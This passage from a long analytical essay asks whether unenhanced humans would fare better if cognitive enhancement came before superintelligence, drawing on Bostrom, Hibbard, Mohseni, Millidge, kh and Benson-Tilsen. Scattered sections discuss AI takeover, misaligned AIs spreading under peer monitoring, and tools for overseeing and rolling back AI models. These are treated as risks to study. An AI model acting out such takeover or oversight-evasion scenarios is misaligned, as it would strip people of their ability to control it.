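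Enhancement is harder to defend than gradual uploading because each new part is supposed to change how the person thinks, rather than work exactly like the part it replaces. Chalmers argues that the person would survive if each stage had enough psychological continuity with the one before. Schneider has considered a theory that people are patterns of information that follow a continuous path through space and time, on which we wouldn't survive uploading but presumably would survive minor gradual enhancements. *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, objects that the theory draws no principled line between the two. Without a clear line, it is difficult to call any one upgrade fatal or to know when to stop.

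People might remain the same individuals after enhancement and still lose the values they wanted to protect. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he compares radical enhancement to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. The aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories intact, so the victims remember their whole lives but now want what the aliens want. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* argues that many of the things we care about most, including Jane Austen's novels and our ways of relating to the people closest to us, assume human-level capacities. A radically enhanced person might lose interest in both.

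The philosopher John Danaher objected that the change could be gradual, with each stage closely linked to the one before. Gradual change helps to show that the person survives, but it does less to protect the person's values. Suppose each upgrade leaves a man with 98% of his concern for his old commitments, which might include promises to relatives who had stayed unenhanced. He would hardly notice the effect of any one upgrade, but only 36% of his concern would be left after 50 upgrades, and only 13% after 100.

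Ordinary life changes values too. A 60-year-old doesn't usually want what she wanted at 15, and few people think that is a reason not to grow up. If an enhanced man's values changed because he understood more, he might be right to welcome the change. Agar's objection is strongest when greater intelligence would make a person bored with something he had good reason to value, such as his marriage, without showing that it had been a mistake.

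Gradual change can be quick in calendar time. An uploaded mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain could spend five years of its own time adjusting to an upgrade while less than two days passed outside. It might therefore keep up with AI without rushing its own development.

But someone else would design the upgrades. A supplier that wanted obedient customers could make them slightly more trusting with each upgrade, and they might sincerely approve of every step. An upload could guard against this by saving a copy of itself before each upgrade and later asking the copy whether it endorsed what the upgraded version had become. The check would work only if the supplier couldn't alter the saved copy and the copy could still understand its successor.

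## Whether people who become posthuman would protect those who do not

People who became posthuman would still have parents, friends and old neighbours who stayed as they were. Even if posthumans never fully caught up with AI, they might be able to help these people in ways no unenhanced person could. They might also neglect or turn on them, and some opponents of enhancement have predicted a war between the two groups.

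### The prediction of genocide

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a treaty that would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo. The three legal scholars expected cloning to lead to attempts at making better children and, if those succeeded, to a new human species or subspecies. They thought these posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior, even as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might anticipate this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They dismissed the hope that everyone would get the same improvements, since fewer than 10% of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care.

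Fear could cause violence between posthumans and ordinary people even without contempt. Suppose ordinary people would lose 100 if posthumans attacked them and 30 if they themselves attacked first. They would do better to attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 30%. Posthumans who understood this would have more reason to attack early, which would further raise the chance of a posthuman attack.

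Annas and colleagues based the scenario on a popular book by the biologist Lee Silver and a series of novels by Nancy Kress, which are not evidence of how enhanced people would behave. They also argued that human rights depend on all people belonging to one species. The journalist Ronald Bailey replied in Reason magazine that political equality has never rested on biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced, so a shared species didn't stop people from treating others as inferior.

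If superintelligence comes first, ordinary people would have little chance of destroying posthumans defended by AIs, so posthumans would have less reason to attack ordinary people out of fear. Posthumans could still feel contempt for ordinary people, but those who needed nothing from them might ignore them.

### Institutions, a continuum and the tallest 90 percent

Bostrom (2003) answered predictions of this kind in *The Transhumanist FAQ*. He agreed that there is always a risk that one group will decide to enslave or kill another, but wrote that modern societies have created laws and institutions to prevent it. He argued that these institutions work even though citizens have unequal abilities. Societies already include people with severe disabilities and people of exceptional strength or talent, so adding some enhanced people wouldn't necessarily tear society apart.

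The law can protect ordinary people today because nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else. The strongest man in a city can't fight off ten police officers, and a brilliant fraudster has to deceive auditors who are nearly as clever. One more very intelligent citizen wouldn't change that, but an AI more capable than all the officers and auditors together would. The police would then need AIs of their own, and the law would protect ordinary people only if those AIs, or whoever controlled them, upheld it. If they did, they could stop a posthuman attack more reliably than any human police force. Superintelligence could therefore make the war that Annas and colleagues feared less likely, but everyone would depend on the AIs.

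Bostrom also doubted that two hostile camps would form. He expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the range of unenhanced people, and suggested that stories about two species are popular because they offer dramatic conflict. Hughes, in *Beyond The Human Race*, points out that people with pacemakers or artificial limbs don't think of themselves as a new species. He expects people to divide instead into those who want wider access to enhancement and those who side with corporations and governments to deny it.

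A continuum needs people at every level, but superintelligence could leave the middle nearly empty. Suppose a million people a year become posthuman and each spends two years at intermediate levels. Only about two million people would be in the middle at any time, compared with billions of unenhanced people at one end and AIs at the other. People can also draw a line through a continuum. Ancestry varies by degrees, but Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 divided the population into two groups and made marriage between them a crime.

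In his last comparison, Bostrom pointed out that the tallest 90% of people could get together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He concluded that a well-organised society can survive even though it contains many possible coalitions strong enough to exterminate everyone else.

The weaker members of such a coalition have a reason not to join, because they might be its next targets. If the tallest 90% of people repeatedly removed everyone else, a person of median height would be removed in the seventh round. People with modest enhancements would have the same reason to defend the unenhanced, since posthumans with better enhancements could later turn on them. The most capable AIs wouldn't share this worry, because they could attack everyone who had ever been human without endangering any AI. The modestly enhanced would be willing allies, but they would be the weakest posthumans.

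Bostrom argued that the creators of a being able to take over the planet would have to give it humane inclinations and show that launching it was safer than the alternatives. He didn't claim that a society's institutions could contain it. He also accepted that inequity, discrimination and stigma could become serious even without a war, and recommended a climate of tolerance, stable democratic constitutions and a stronger international rule of law. These measures would help most while people could still enforce them. After that, ordinary people might need help from posthumans.

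### Family and affection

A posthuman woman might protect her unenhanced brother because she loves him. She could explain a contract to him, pay his rent or demand an investigation if he disappeared. She could do this without a law requiring it and without him having any leverage, and most people already do such things for relatives who can't repay them.

Many unenhanced people would have no posthuman relatives or close friends. Suppose everyone has 20 close relatives and friends, and posthumans are spread evenly through the population. If 1% of people were posthuman, about 18% of the others would be close to at least one. If 10% were, about 88% would be. In practice, enhancement would probably be concentrated in wealthy families and countries, so a few unenhanced people would be close to many posthumans and most would be close to none.

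Protection that depends on affection will also last only if the affection extends to later generations. If the woman lives for 1,000 years and her brother for 90, she will spend most of her life without him. She may care about his children, but she might feel no closer to his descendants in the year 2500 than most people now feel to fifth cousins.

Greater intelligence could lead a posthuman to care about more people. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggests measuring a mind's intelligence by the number of people it can know well. Humans can manage about 200, and he thinks large computers will eventually manage billions. A posthuman who knew a million people as well as we know our friends might find it harder to ignore them. But she could know them well without being fond of them, and Hibbard expects this knowledge to give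 its owner enormous power to predict and influence people.

### A law that covers both

Posthumans would want courts to protect their property and bodies. If the same law covered everyone who began as a human or descended from one, a ruling against unenhanced people could be used against posthumans too. Posthumans would therefore have a reason, which AIs lack, to uphold that law.

Posthumans might also lose their enhancements. If 1% lost them each year, through failed implants or unpaid upgrade bills, 26% would lose them within 30 years. That risk would give posthumans a reason to support the rights of unenhanced people, much as healthy workers have a reason to support disability insurance. Uploads with reliable backups would face less risk, so they would have less reason to support those rights.

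Posthumans could avoid both risks by writing separate rules for people who had never been enhanced. Hibbard thinks this is certain to happen in a society with an enormous range of intelligence, because the law already makes such distinctions. Children have their own legal system in many countries. In 2002 the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, but in the first half of the 20th century the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised many such people. Hibbard's forecast is too confident, but these examples show that a separate status can protect people or expose them to abuse, and that the people who have it seldom decide which it does.

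### Control of something AI needs

Posthumans could do more for others if AIs depended on them. But in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni shows that supplying something an AI needs isn't enough to secure a good deal if others can supply it too. Suppose two identical companies can each make the chips an AI needs, and each will have $10 million if it sells the AI nothing. If one demands a deal that leaves it with $60 million, the other can win the sale by accepting $59 million. They keep undercutting each other until the winner also ends up with $10 million, however much the AI needs the chips. If three companies would have $10 million, $15 million and $20 million without a sale, the winner ends up with at most $15 million, because the second company would accept anything above that.

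Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, meaning something the AI can't get from anyone else. Becoming posthuman doesn't create one. If an engineer is uploaded twice, the AI can get the same work from either copy, so neither has leverage over it. An unenhanced woman who owned the world's only advanced chip factory could bargain very well. Several suppliers could create a chokepoint by agreeing to sell only as a group, but each could then gain by secretly selling for less.

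If a group of posthumans controlled a chokepoint, everyone else would depend on how that group treated them, which Mohseni describes as the alignment question "asked of people". Like the resource-rich states in *Intelligence Curse*, the group might neglect people it didn't need.

Even a generous group might not be able to support everyone. In the bargaining model's worked example, humanity needs 20% of all resources to match the pre-AI baseline, but an AI that is 85% independent of people gives up at most 15%. A group that made up 5% of the population would need only 1%. If it secured the full 15%, it would have 15 times what it needed, but if it shared equally with everyone else, each person would have only three-quarters of what they needed.

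Mohseni notes that humans can be above the baseline on average while most people are below it. Proposals to make AI safer by controlling the chip supply therefore also need to specify who would benefit from that control.

### Speaking to AI on others' behalf

Posthumans who controlled nothing could still try to persuade AIs. They would remember being ordinary humans, and they might understand an AI's plans well enough to notice if one would ruin a town's water supply. If the AI cared about the townspeople but had misunderstood what they needed, a good advocate could make a large difference.

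Advocacy would help most if the AI cared about the townspeople but was mistaken or undecided. An AI that didn't care about them would have no reason to listen unless it wanted something from the advocate, and one that cared and understood people perfectly might not need an advocate.

In the 16th century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas argued at the Spanish court for the native peoples of the Americas. King Charles issued the New Laws in 1542, which would gradually have ended the grants that let colonists demand native labour. Colonists in Peru rebelled, and in 1545 Charles repealed the clause that had stopped them from leaving these grants to their heirs. Las Casas could persuade the king to support reform but couldn't make him value it enough to fight a war over it. Posthumans who spoke up for ordinary people might face a similar problem if an AI had to give up a lot to help those people.

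Like the nurse's AI representative, an advocate might be disloyal. She could ask for things that benefit posthumans and describe them as concessions to everyone.

### Wealth, intelligence and exclusion

Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, argues that others may need protection from posthumans. All humans now have roughly the same intelligence, in the sense that we can learn one another's languages and share the same daily skills. Once people can buy larger brains, the rich will be able to buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. The most intelligent will eventually speak languages that others can never learn, which will shut most people out of social decisions.

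To illustrate the loop, suppose someone with $1 million earns 5% a year, and each doubling of wealth buys enough intelligence to raise the return by one percentage point. A man who starts with $2 million therefore earns 6% at first. After 50 years he has nearly four times as much as a woman who started with $1 million, and the gap is still widening. If intelligence did not affect returns, he would still have twice as much as she does.

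Hibbard's *Societies of Intelligent Agents* states the loop as a hypothesis about free markets in which people can exchange wealth for mental capacity. He supports it partly with his earlier work on a prediction game that rewards successful players with more computing capacity. People in a real market might diverge less than the players in that game, because extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns or clever investors might compete away one another's profits. Governments could also tax the winners while they still had the power to do so.

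Hibbard also mentions divergence between the machines that serve different people. A rich man could keep using his profits to rent better AI without changing his brain. If superintelligence comes first, this inequality could grow for years before enhancement is available, and the first posthumans might already be far richer than everyone else. Hibbard expects politics to favour teaming AI with wealthy and powerful people, even though voters would want to stop AI from taking control of everyone.

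His claim about language is more plausible than it may sound. In his model, a sentence is a compressed description of what a speaker has observed, useful only to a listener who can recognise the things it describes. A posthuman might have one word for a pattern in 10,000 prices that no unenhanced person could perceive. Hughes objects that nobody proposes posthumans who couldn't communicate with people or have moral relationships with them. But adults communicate with small children and love them, and still don't let them vote.

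Posthumans could explain to unenhanced people what each policy would do. A woman doesn't need to understand the 10,000 prices to know whether she wants her rent to rise by a fifth, and she could vote on that if the explanation were truthful. However, the posthumans would still choose which consequences to mention.

Hibbard proposes a new social contract under which anyone who wanted much more than ordinary human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. Unhappiness would count for more than happiness, so that a majority couldn't benefit from oppressing a minority. Every death would count as the greatest possible unhappiness. A public authority would license only minds that met this standard.

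The authority would have to examine people's motives before it enhanced them, because they might deceive it afterwards. It would also have to keep its power when the richest applicants wanted the rules changed. Most importantly, superintelligence would have to be subject to the same contract from the start. Otherwise the authority would regulate human enhancement while AIs without such values became more capable than everyone it had licensed.

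### Whether care would last

Posthumans might start out generous and still have uncaring successors. Mohseni gives a condition for when misaligned AIs take over a population, which could also apply to posthumans, although Mohseni doesn't apply it to them. Suppose caring posthumans give 10% of their resources to unenhanced people and others give nothing. If posthumans multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, those who give nothing will spread unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. If the penalty is half of an offender's resources, somebody has to catch at least one offender in five.

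The speed depends on how quickly posthumans multiply. A round of growth might take 25 years for families that raise children and a month for uploads that copy themselves. In the table, 1% of posthumans give nothing at the start, and in each round every type multiplies in proportion to what it keeps.

| Average penalty for giving nothing | Rounds until most posthumans give nothing | If a round takes 25 years | If a round takes a month |
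|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 1,100 years | under 4 years |
| 5% | 85 | 2,125 years | about 7 years |
| 9% | 416 | 10,400 years | about 35 years |
| 10% or more | Never | Never | Never |

Posthumans who had children in the ordinary way would have centuries to notice the change and respond, while uploads might have less than one parliamentary term.

If posthumans policed themselves, enforcement would weaken as the share of uncaring posthumans grew, just as it does among AIs that monitor one another. With the detection rate and penalty from the AI example, enforcement would keep working until two-thirds of posthumans gave nothing, compared with one-third of AIs, because caring posthumans give up 10% while caring AIs give up 20%. Modest generosity is therefore easier to maintain. AIs could monitor posthumans instead, but an AI that would reliably punish them for neglecting ordinary people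 would probably be willing to help those people itself.

Caring posthumans would also be tempted to leave the giving to one another. Mohseni shows that if several AIs care about people to different degrees, an AI gives only when every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants people to be looked after but doesn't mind who does it. A posthuman who would feed a hungry village if nobody else did might keep his money if a kinder neighbour was already feeding it. Human donors don't behave quite like this, since many want to help personally, and posthumans might keep that motive.

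The growth assumption may also be wrong for posthumans. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints asks its members to give it a tenth of their income, yet it has grown from six members in 1830 to more than 17 million through conversion and large families. Its members also benefit from one another's help. Generous posthumans might likewise attract recruits or earn more trust in business, so giving away 10% might not leave them any poorer in the long run. But church members give the tenth to their own church, so the example is less encouraging about generosity to outsiders.

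If the economy grew fast enough, even a shrinking minority who cared about unenhanced people could be enough to support them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* suggests that, if growth were extreme enough, the few wealthy Americans who care about causes abroad might be able to end material poverty. Suppose the carers' share of all wealth fell from 99% to 1% while total wealth grew a thousandfold. Their wealth would still be about ten times what it was at the start. A tenth of it would buy plenty of medicine and food, but perhaps not land, whose price could rise with everyone else's wealth.

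### Communities that refuse enhancement

Some people would turn down enhancement even if posthumans offered it free. Bostrom suggested that an ideal society might let them form independent, voluntarily secluded communities where they could keep traditional ways of life or try new ones. He recognised that each community's autonomy would have to be balanced against the security of outsiders and the protection of vulnerable people inside.

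The Amish have something like this arrangement in North America. They limit their use of technology and run their own schools, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. One justice objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. That objection would be more serious for enhancement, because a child whose parents refused it might be unable to catch up later if it worked best in young brains. Outsiders would then have a stronger reason to intervene.

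Seclusion alone doesn't make a community safe. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, reject nearly all contact and have killed intruders with bows and arrows, but their safety depends on India, which forbids anyone to approach and has chosen not to occupy the island. A community of unenhanced people would depend on similar restraint by AIs and posthumans.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that if even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation, a superintelligence is unlikely to see humans as a threat to the resources it needs. It adds that keeping humans well would probably take very few of those resources. But people have also taken back protected land when they wanted it. In 1913 the US Congress allowed San Francisco to dam the Hetch Hetchy Valley, which lies inside Yosemite National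 Park. AIs or posthumans could also harm a community of unenhanced humans without crossing its border, for example by polluting its air.

The ability to leave could provide some protection. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI willing to steal whatever people produce. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI limits its theft to avoid driving them away. If they are trapped, the AI takes some of what they make but not all. They can even force a patient AI to pay in advance by threatening to produce only enough to live on. These protections depend on the AI wanting what people produce, so they would not restrain an AI that wanted only the land under a self-sufficient village.

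Outsiders would also want to be sure that the community wasn't dangerous. A secluded town could build a biological weapon or an unsafe AI just as any other town could, so posthumans might insist on inspections. The community would lose some privacy by accepting them, but outsiders would have one less reason to shut it down.

Population growth could turn a generous arrangement into a strict one. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 400 million in 200 years. A protector who had granted a fixed area of land would eventually have to add more, let people become poorer or limit births. Mohseni observes that some very unequal partnerships in nature last because the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. A community could keep control of its own births by agreeing on a limit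 before the land ran out.

People who leave an unenhanced community to become posthuman could be its best protectors. If a tenth of each generation left, most of those who stayed would have a friend or relative among the posthumans, and each generation would renew these ties. The community would have to accept losing some of its children to a life it had rejected. Some Amish churches shun baptised members who leave, and a community that shunned its posthumans in the same way would cut itself off from the outsiders with the most reason to defend it.

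## Whether unenhanced people would fare better if enhancement came first

If cognitive enhancement comes before superintelligence, an unenhanced person of ordinary ability will be outmatched by her neighbours' children rather than by machines. Several writers think she would be much safer in that case, but others think enhanced people would be harder to trust than AI.

### Staying useful among enhanced people

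In the LessWrong essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, the pseudonymous writer kh argues that humans should become more capable, mainly through biology and education, and that nobody should build AI smarter than humans for at least the next 100 years. The essay lists only the advantages of this path and doesn't weigh them against those of AI.

Enhanced people would still be expensive to create and feed. A company with one brilliant engineer couldn't copy her a thousand times overnight, so it would keep hiring ordinary engineers. kh therefore expects people with an IQ of 100 to remain employable for a long time. The table shows how much of total output would still come from unenhanced workers if enhanced workers produced several times as much per hour in every job.

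| Share of workers who are enhanced | If they are twice as productive | If they are 5 times as productive | If they are 20 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

If a tenth of workers were enhanced and five times as productive as the rest, a general strike by the unenhanced would stop nearly two-thirds of production. They would lose this leverage if enhancement became common, and could lose it sooner if enhanced engineers invented machines that replaced them. kh's path permits such machines as long as they aren't smarter than humans.

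Ordinary people would also find it easier to work with enhanced people than with AIs. kh imagines AIs that do research on a server in an internal code humans can't read. A human might be able to do some useful part of the work, but explaining that part to her would take the AIs more effort than doing it themselves. A brilliant human manager has the same problem with a slower employee, but to a lesser degree.

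Enhanced people would need the same air, food and temperatures as everyone else, so they couldn't easily make the planet unlivable for others without harming themselves, whereas AI could run in places where no human could breathe. Enhanced people would also need many of the same laws as unenhanced people. kh gives the example of a law against manipulating the parents of a child genius out of their property, which would also protect the Amish. If enhancement began with embryos, nearly all of the first enhanced generation would have unenhanced parents. Such family ties would be far more common than if a few wealthy adults became posthuman after superintelligence.

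Some of kh's reasons for preferring enhancement have nothing to do with the welfare of unenhanced people. kh imagines enhanced humans who live inside a huge dome and kill everyone outside by polluting or levelling the land. kh calls this very bad, but adds that "it would still be a human future, and that's pretty important". The people outside the dome would have little reason to care that their killers were human. For unenhanced people, the arguments about work, law and family matter much more than the argument that humanity's successors should be human.

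### Whether enhanced people would be harder to align than AI

In November 2025 Beren Millidge argued that a future of highly enhanced humans is more frightening than one with AI. He imagines enhancement on an industrial scale, where a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million enhanced children at $100,000 each, about as many children as are born in China annually. Some might have IQs above 300, though a score that high may not be meaningful. Everyone else would soon depend on their decisions, so the enhanced would need to care about ordinary people, just as an AI would.

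Millidge thinks developers have much better tools for aligning AI than anyone has for aligning enhanced humans. Developers know how they trained an AI, can read some of its reasoning, and can test thousands of copies. If a new version behaves badly, they can go back to an earlier one. None of this is possible with a child. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years, and geneticists have few extremely intelligent people to study. Humans also have selfish drives, power often makes them worse, and clever sociopaths already know how to hide their intentions. Millidge sees no humane way to correct the mistake if a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be sociopaths.

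Millidge concedes that enhanced humans would arrive much later than AI, probably in the closing decades of this century, which would leave more time to prepare. The first enhanced babies would also give society 10 to 20 years' warning before they had much influence. kh wrote the list of advantages to rebut Millidge's claim that the later date was the only advantage.

One of kh's replies is that a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built and raised. If people now have reasonably good values, slightly modified people who grow up in similar societies should too. Millidge doubts that biology is so important. He thinks our moral values come mostly from culture and language, which AI can learn, and points out that they have changed enormously over the centuries. But learning human morality doesn't make someone act on it, as sociopaths show. kh's reply is persuasive for a gain of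 20 or 30 IQ points, but much less so for a mind as unusual as the ones Millidge imagines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think enhanced humans would pose no major alignment problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. They make this argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they have in mind researchers only one or two steps beyond Einstein, and they want these researchers to start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. They also accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. Their confidence therefore doesn't extend to the 10 million children a year that Millidge describes.

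Millidge considers the variety among humans a disadvantage of enhancement, because developers who had aligned one AI could copy it, while every enhanced person would be a new case. But copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and so does each enhanced person. If a company runs ten copies of the model, there is a 10% chance that all ten are dangerous. If ten enhanced people have independent characters, there is a 65% chance that at least one is dangerous, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a majority are.

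Enhanced humans are safer than AI if the good ones can restrain the bad, but less safe if a single bad individual could destroy everyone, for example with a biological weapon. A commenter on kh's essay finds it acceptable for 1% of enhanced people to be psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them. This would be too optimistic if parents all selected for the same genes and those genes also affected character.

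Millidge's comparison also leaves out who would be able to inspect, copy and retrain the AI. These abilities protect ordinary people only if whoever has them is on their side. Otherwise they give a company or a government a perfectly obedient workforce. Nobody could own enhanced people or retrain them overnight. kh expects them to grow up in many families and countries, which would make a monopoly on intelligence much less likely. So the features that make enhanced people hard to align would also make it hard for a few people to use them to take power.

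### A continuum or a caste

Another commenter on kh's essay asked what would happen if humanity split into a very intelligent group and everyone else. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would probably be quite bad, but thought it unlikely for at least a few generations. He limited his answer to reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children.

He expects reprogenetics to spread slowly and visibly, so governments would have time to respond to growing inequality. While some parents tried the newest methods, many more would be gaining access to older, weaker ones. Some parents would want only to reduce disease risk, some would want to add a few IQ points, and others would want to add as many as possible. He roughly estimates that the genetic effects scientists can currently use account for only about 20% of the variation in IQ. Parents could shift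 the range of likely outcomes but couldn't make it narrow, so even groups that wanted to separate would overlap.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this point may need numbers to have much force. Suppose IQ has a standard deviation of 15 among both enhanced and unenhanced people. The table shows how often a randomly chosen unenhanced person would outscore a randomly chosen enhanced one.

| Average gain from enhancement | Chance that the unenhanced person scores higher |
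|---|---|
| 10 points | 32% |
| 30 points | 8% |
| 50 points | 1% |
| 105 points | less than 1 in a million |

Random genetic variation alone would keep enhanced and unenhanced people mixed if enhancement added 10 points, but not if it added 50. If everyone had either no enhancement or the 105-point gain that Benson-Tilsen ultimately wants, they would form two separate groups. A continuum up to that level would require many people with intermediate gains, so the pace and price of enhancement matter more than genetic randomness.

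Marriages between enhanced and unenhanced people could also produce people with abilities in between. If a man with a genetic gain of 50 points had children with an unenhanced woman, the children would inherit about 25 points on average, and their own children with unenhanced partners about 12. Unenhanced families could gain some of the advantage this way without visiting a clinic. This would happen much less if enhanced people mostly married one another, as university graduates often do.

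Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong reprogenetics could cost between $5,000 and $25,000 per child, not much more than IVF does now. He says this would require open science, competition and sensible regulation. He also suggests that governments offer vouchers that parents could spend on any genetic choice, so that officials couldn't steer what kind of children people had.

All of this is a plan for a technology that doesn't yet exist, and it has little funding. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) describes $2–4 million in planned grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for human self-enhancement and empowerment. In it, Benson-Tilsen, who helps recommend the grants, lists how to make enhancement widely accessible as an open question.

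His *HIA and X-risk part 2* (human intelligence amplification and existential risk) also collects arguments against his own programme. He doesn't endorse all of them, but says some give him real pause. A large first cohort of enhanced people might form a close community whose members failed to notice one another's mistakes, while the rest of society trusted them too much. Unenhanced people might stop believing they had any say in the future. Enhanced people might become antisocial or reckless if others persecuted them. These divisions could arise even if test scores formed a continuum.

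### What smarter humans would do about AI

Even if enhanced people treated unenhanced people well, those unenhanced people might still live to see superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book considers how enhancement would affect that transition. Speeding up everything equally, including AI research and work on controlling AI, would only make the same events happen sooner, so enhancement would help only if it sped up some kinds of progress more than others.

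Bostrom distinguished risks that accumulate while the world stays in a dangerous state, such as the risk of nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Waiting increases the accumulated risk, so if other catastrophes had a 0.1% chance each year, a 50-year wait would add about a 5% risk. But the risk of the transition depends mainly on how well people have prepared for it. Bostrom thought smarter people would be better prepared, because people would have to solve the control problem mostly by foresight. He wanted superintelligence to come after work on control had made enough progress, but before other technologies that might be even harder to survive.

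Benson-Tilsen similarly argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that extra intelligence should help people trying to align AGI more than it helps reckless developers. Causing great harm is easier than doing great good, just as cutting someone is easier than performing surgery. Reckless developers can also learn from each failed attempt to build AGI, while people who want to align it may get only one attempt. He also argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it.

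He replies to that last argument in his second essay. Laws and institutions have adapted to people of roughly today's ability, so that level may be better than a random one, and any rapid change could disrupt the regulation of dangerous technology. He also suggests why the reckless side might gain more from extra intelligence. Many researchers can work on AI capabilities at once and quickly see what works, whereas alignment researchers have fewer informative experiments. Regulation depends largely on the slow work of persuading the public and legislators, most of whom would be unenhanced adults.

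Suppose researchers at their present pace would need 30 years to build superintelligence and 45 to learn how to align it. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would build it in 15 years and learn to align it in 22.5, so the dangerous gap would shrink from 15 years to 7.5. To close the gap, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research at least one and a half times as much as it sped up AI development.

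A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts that intelligence helps much with the decisions that matter most. Several million people may already have an IQ above 145, yet the commenter says almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. But most of those people work in unrelated fields, and many may think the risk is small. Their absence suggests that intelligence doesn't automatically make people work on a problem, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence wouldn't help those who do.

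To avoid a race between enhancement and AI, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first and then give enhanced researchers years or decades to solve alignment. They don't think the enhancement plan "can run alongside AI development", because even brilliant researchers probably couldn't align a superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of their supplement, adds that smarter people might design better treaties and policies.

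*More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises their proposed halt to AI development rather than the enhancement. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 graphics processors without international monitoring. According to Collier, more mainstream AI safety organisations think such rules are impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy. She argues that the case for a halt depends on AI leaping suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that if AI improved more continuously, researchers could learn from weaker systems and would have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a sudden leap.

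Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal matters to unenhanced people even if it is impractical, because they want the enhanced researchers eventually to build a truly aligned superintelligence rather than take charge themselves. Unenhanced people would still lose their economic leverage, but the AI would be more likely to care about them.

### Comparing the two orders

Enhancement would probably change politics slowly. Suppose clinics began enhancing half of all newborns, everyone voted from 18 and lived to 80, and the number of births stayed constant. After 49 years, enhanced people would make up only a quarter of voters, and the unenhanced would keep a majority until 80 years had passed. Enhanced politicians might fill most high offices long before then, but they would still need unenhanced people's votes, and they would need many unenhanced people to serve as police officers and soldiers.

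| | Superintelligence first | Enhancement first |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | AI could replace nearly all workers within years | Ordinary work would remain useful for decades, unless enhanced people automated it |
| Political voice | Voters could keep their rights but lose the power to enforce them | The unenhanced could remain a majority for generations |
| Concentration of power | A few owners, or the AIs themselves, could control most of the economy | Many families and countries would share the gains if access were wide |
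| Divisions among humans | Ranks based on ability could stay the same, but owners could pull far ahead | The unenhanced would fall in rank, and people might split into hostile groups |
| Speed | New versions could spread within days | Each generation would take about 20 years to grow up |
| Reversibility | Developers could restore an older model, but only while they still controlled AI | Governments could close the clinics but couldn't decently undo anyone's enhancement |

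The unenhanced woman would probably have more bargaining power but lower social status if enhancement came before superintelligence than if it came after. If she cares most about how she compares with the people around her, she might reasonably prefer superintelligence first, as long as it is safe and she has a secure income.

Slowness is probably the most important advantage of enhancement, because it would give people time to find out what was going wrong and respond. kh notes that a human government can regulate a change that takes human lifetimes much better than one that takes months. The slow pace also partly makes up for enhancement being hard to reverse. If the first 10,000 enhanced children turned out to be unusually cruel, society would have to live with them, but it could refuse to enhance any more. This would be harder if other countries continued, or if the children were already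 powerful by the time anyone noticed.

### Whether the loss would only be postponed

Enhancement first would permanently protect unenhanced people's position only if enhancement stopped at a level where they still mattered and nobody ever built superintelligence. Biology might impose such a limit for a while. kh points out that skulls can't grow much larger and that today's gene pool contains a limited number of variants that raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to reach a ceiling fairly quickly and stay there for at least some decades. But a population with many more geniuses would be well placed to get past that ceiling, through better brain implants or uploading, or to build superintelligence in secret.

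A long delay would still be worth a great deal to people alive now. For a woman of 40, keeping her job, her vote and her place in society for another 50 years would be about as good as keeping them forever. Her grandchildren would face the same problem later, perhaps among people who had grown used to sharing the world with more capable minds. The delay would be less attractive to someone old or ill.

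Whether she should prefer enhancement first depends on how likely each order is to end well for her. Let a be the chance that superintelligence treats unenhanced people well if it comes first, and b the chance that it does so if enhanced humans build it later. Let m be the chance that enhanced people ruin her prospects before then, and r the chance that some other catastrophe does. Enhancement first gives her a better chance if:

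(1 − m) × (1 − r) × b > a

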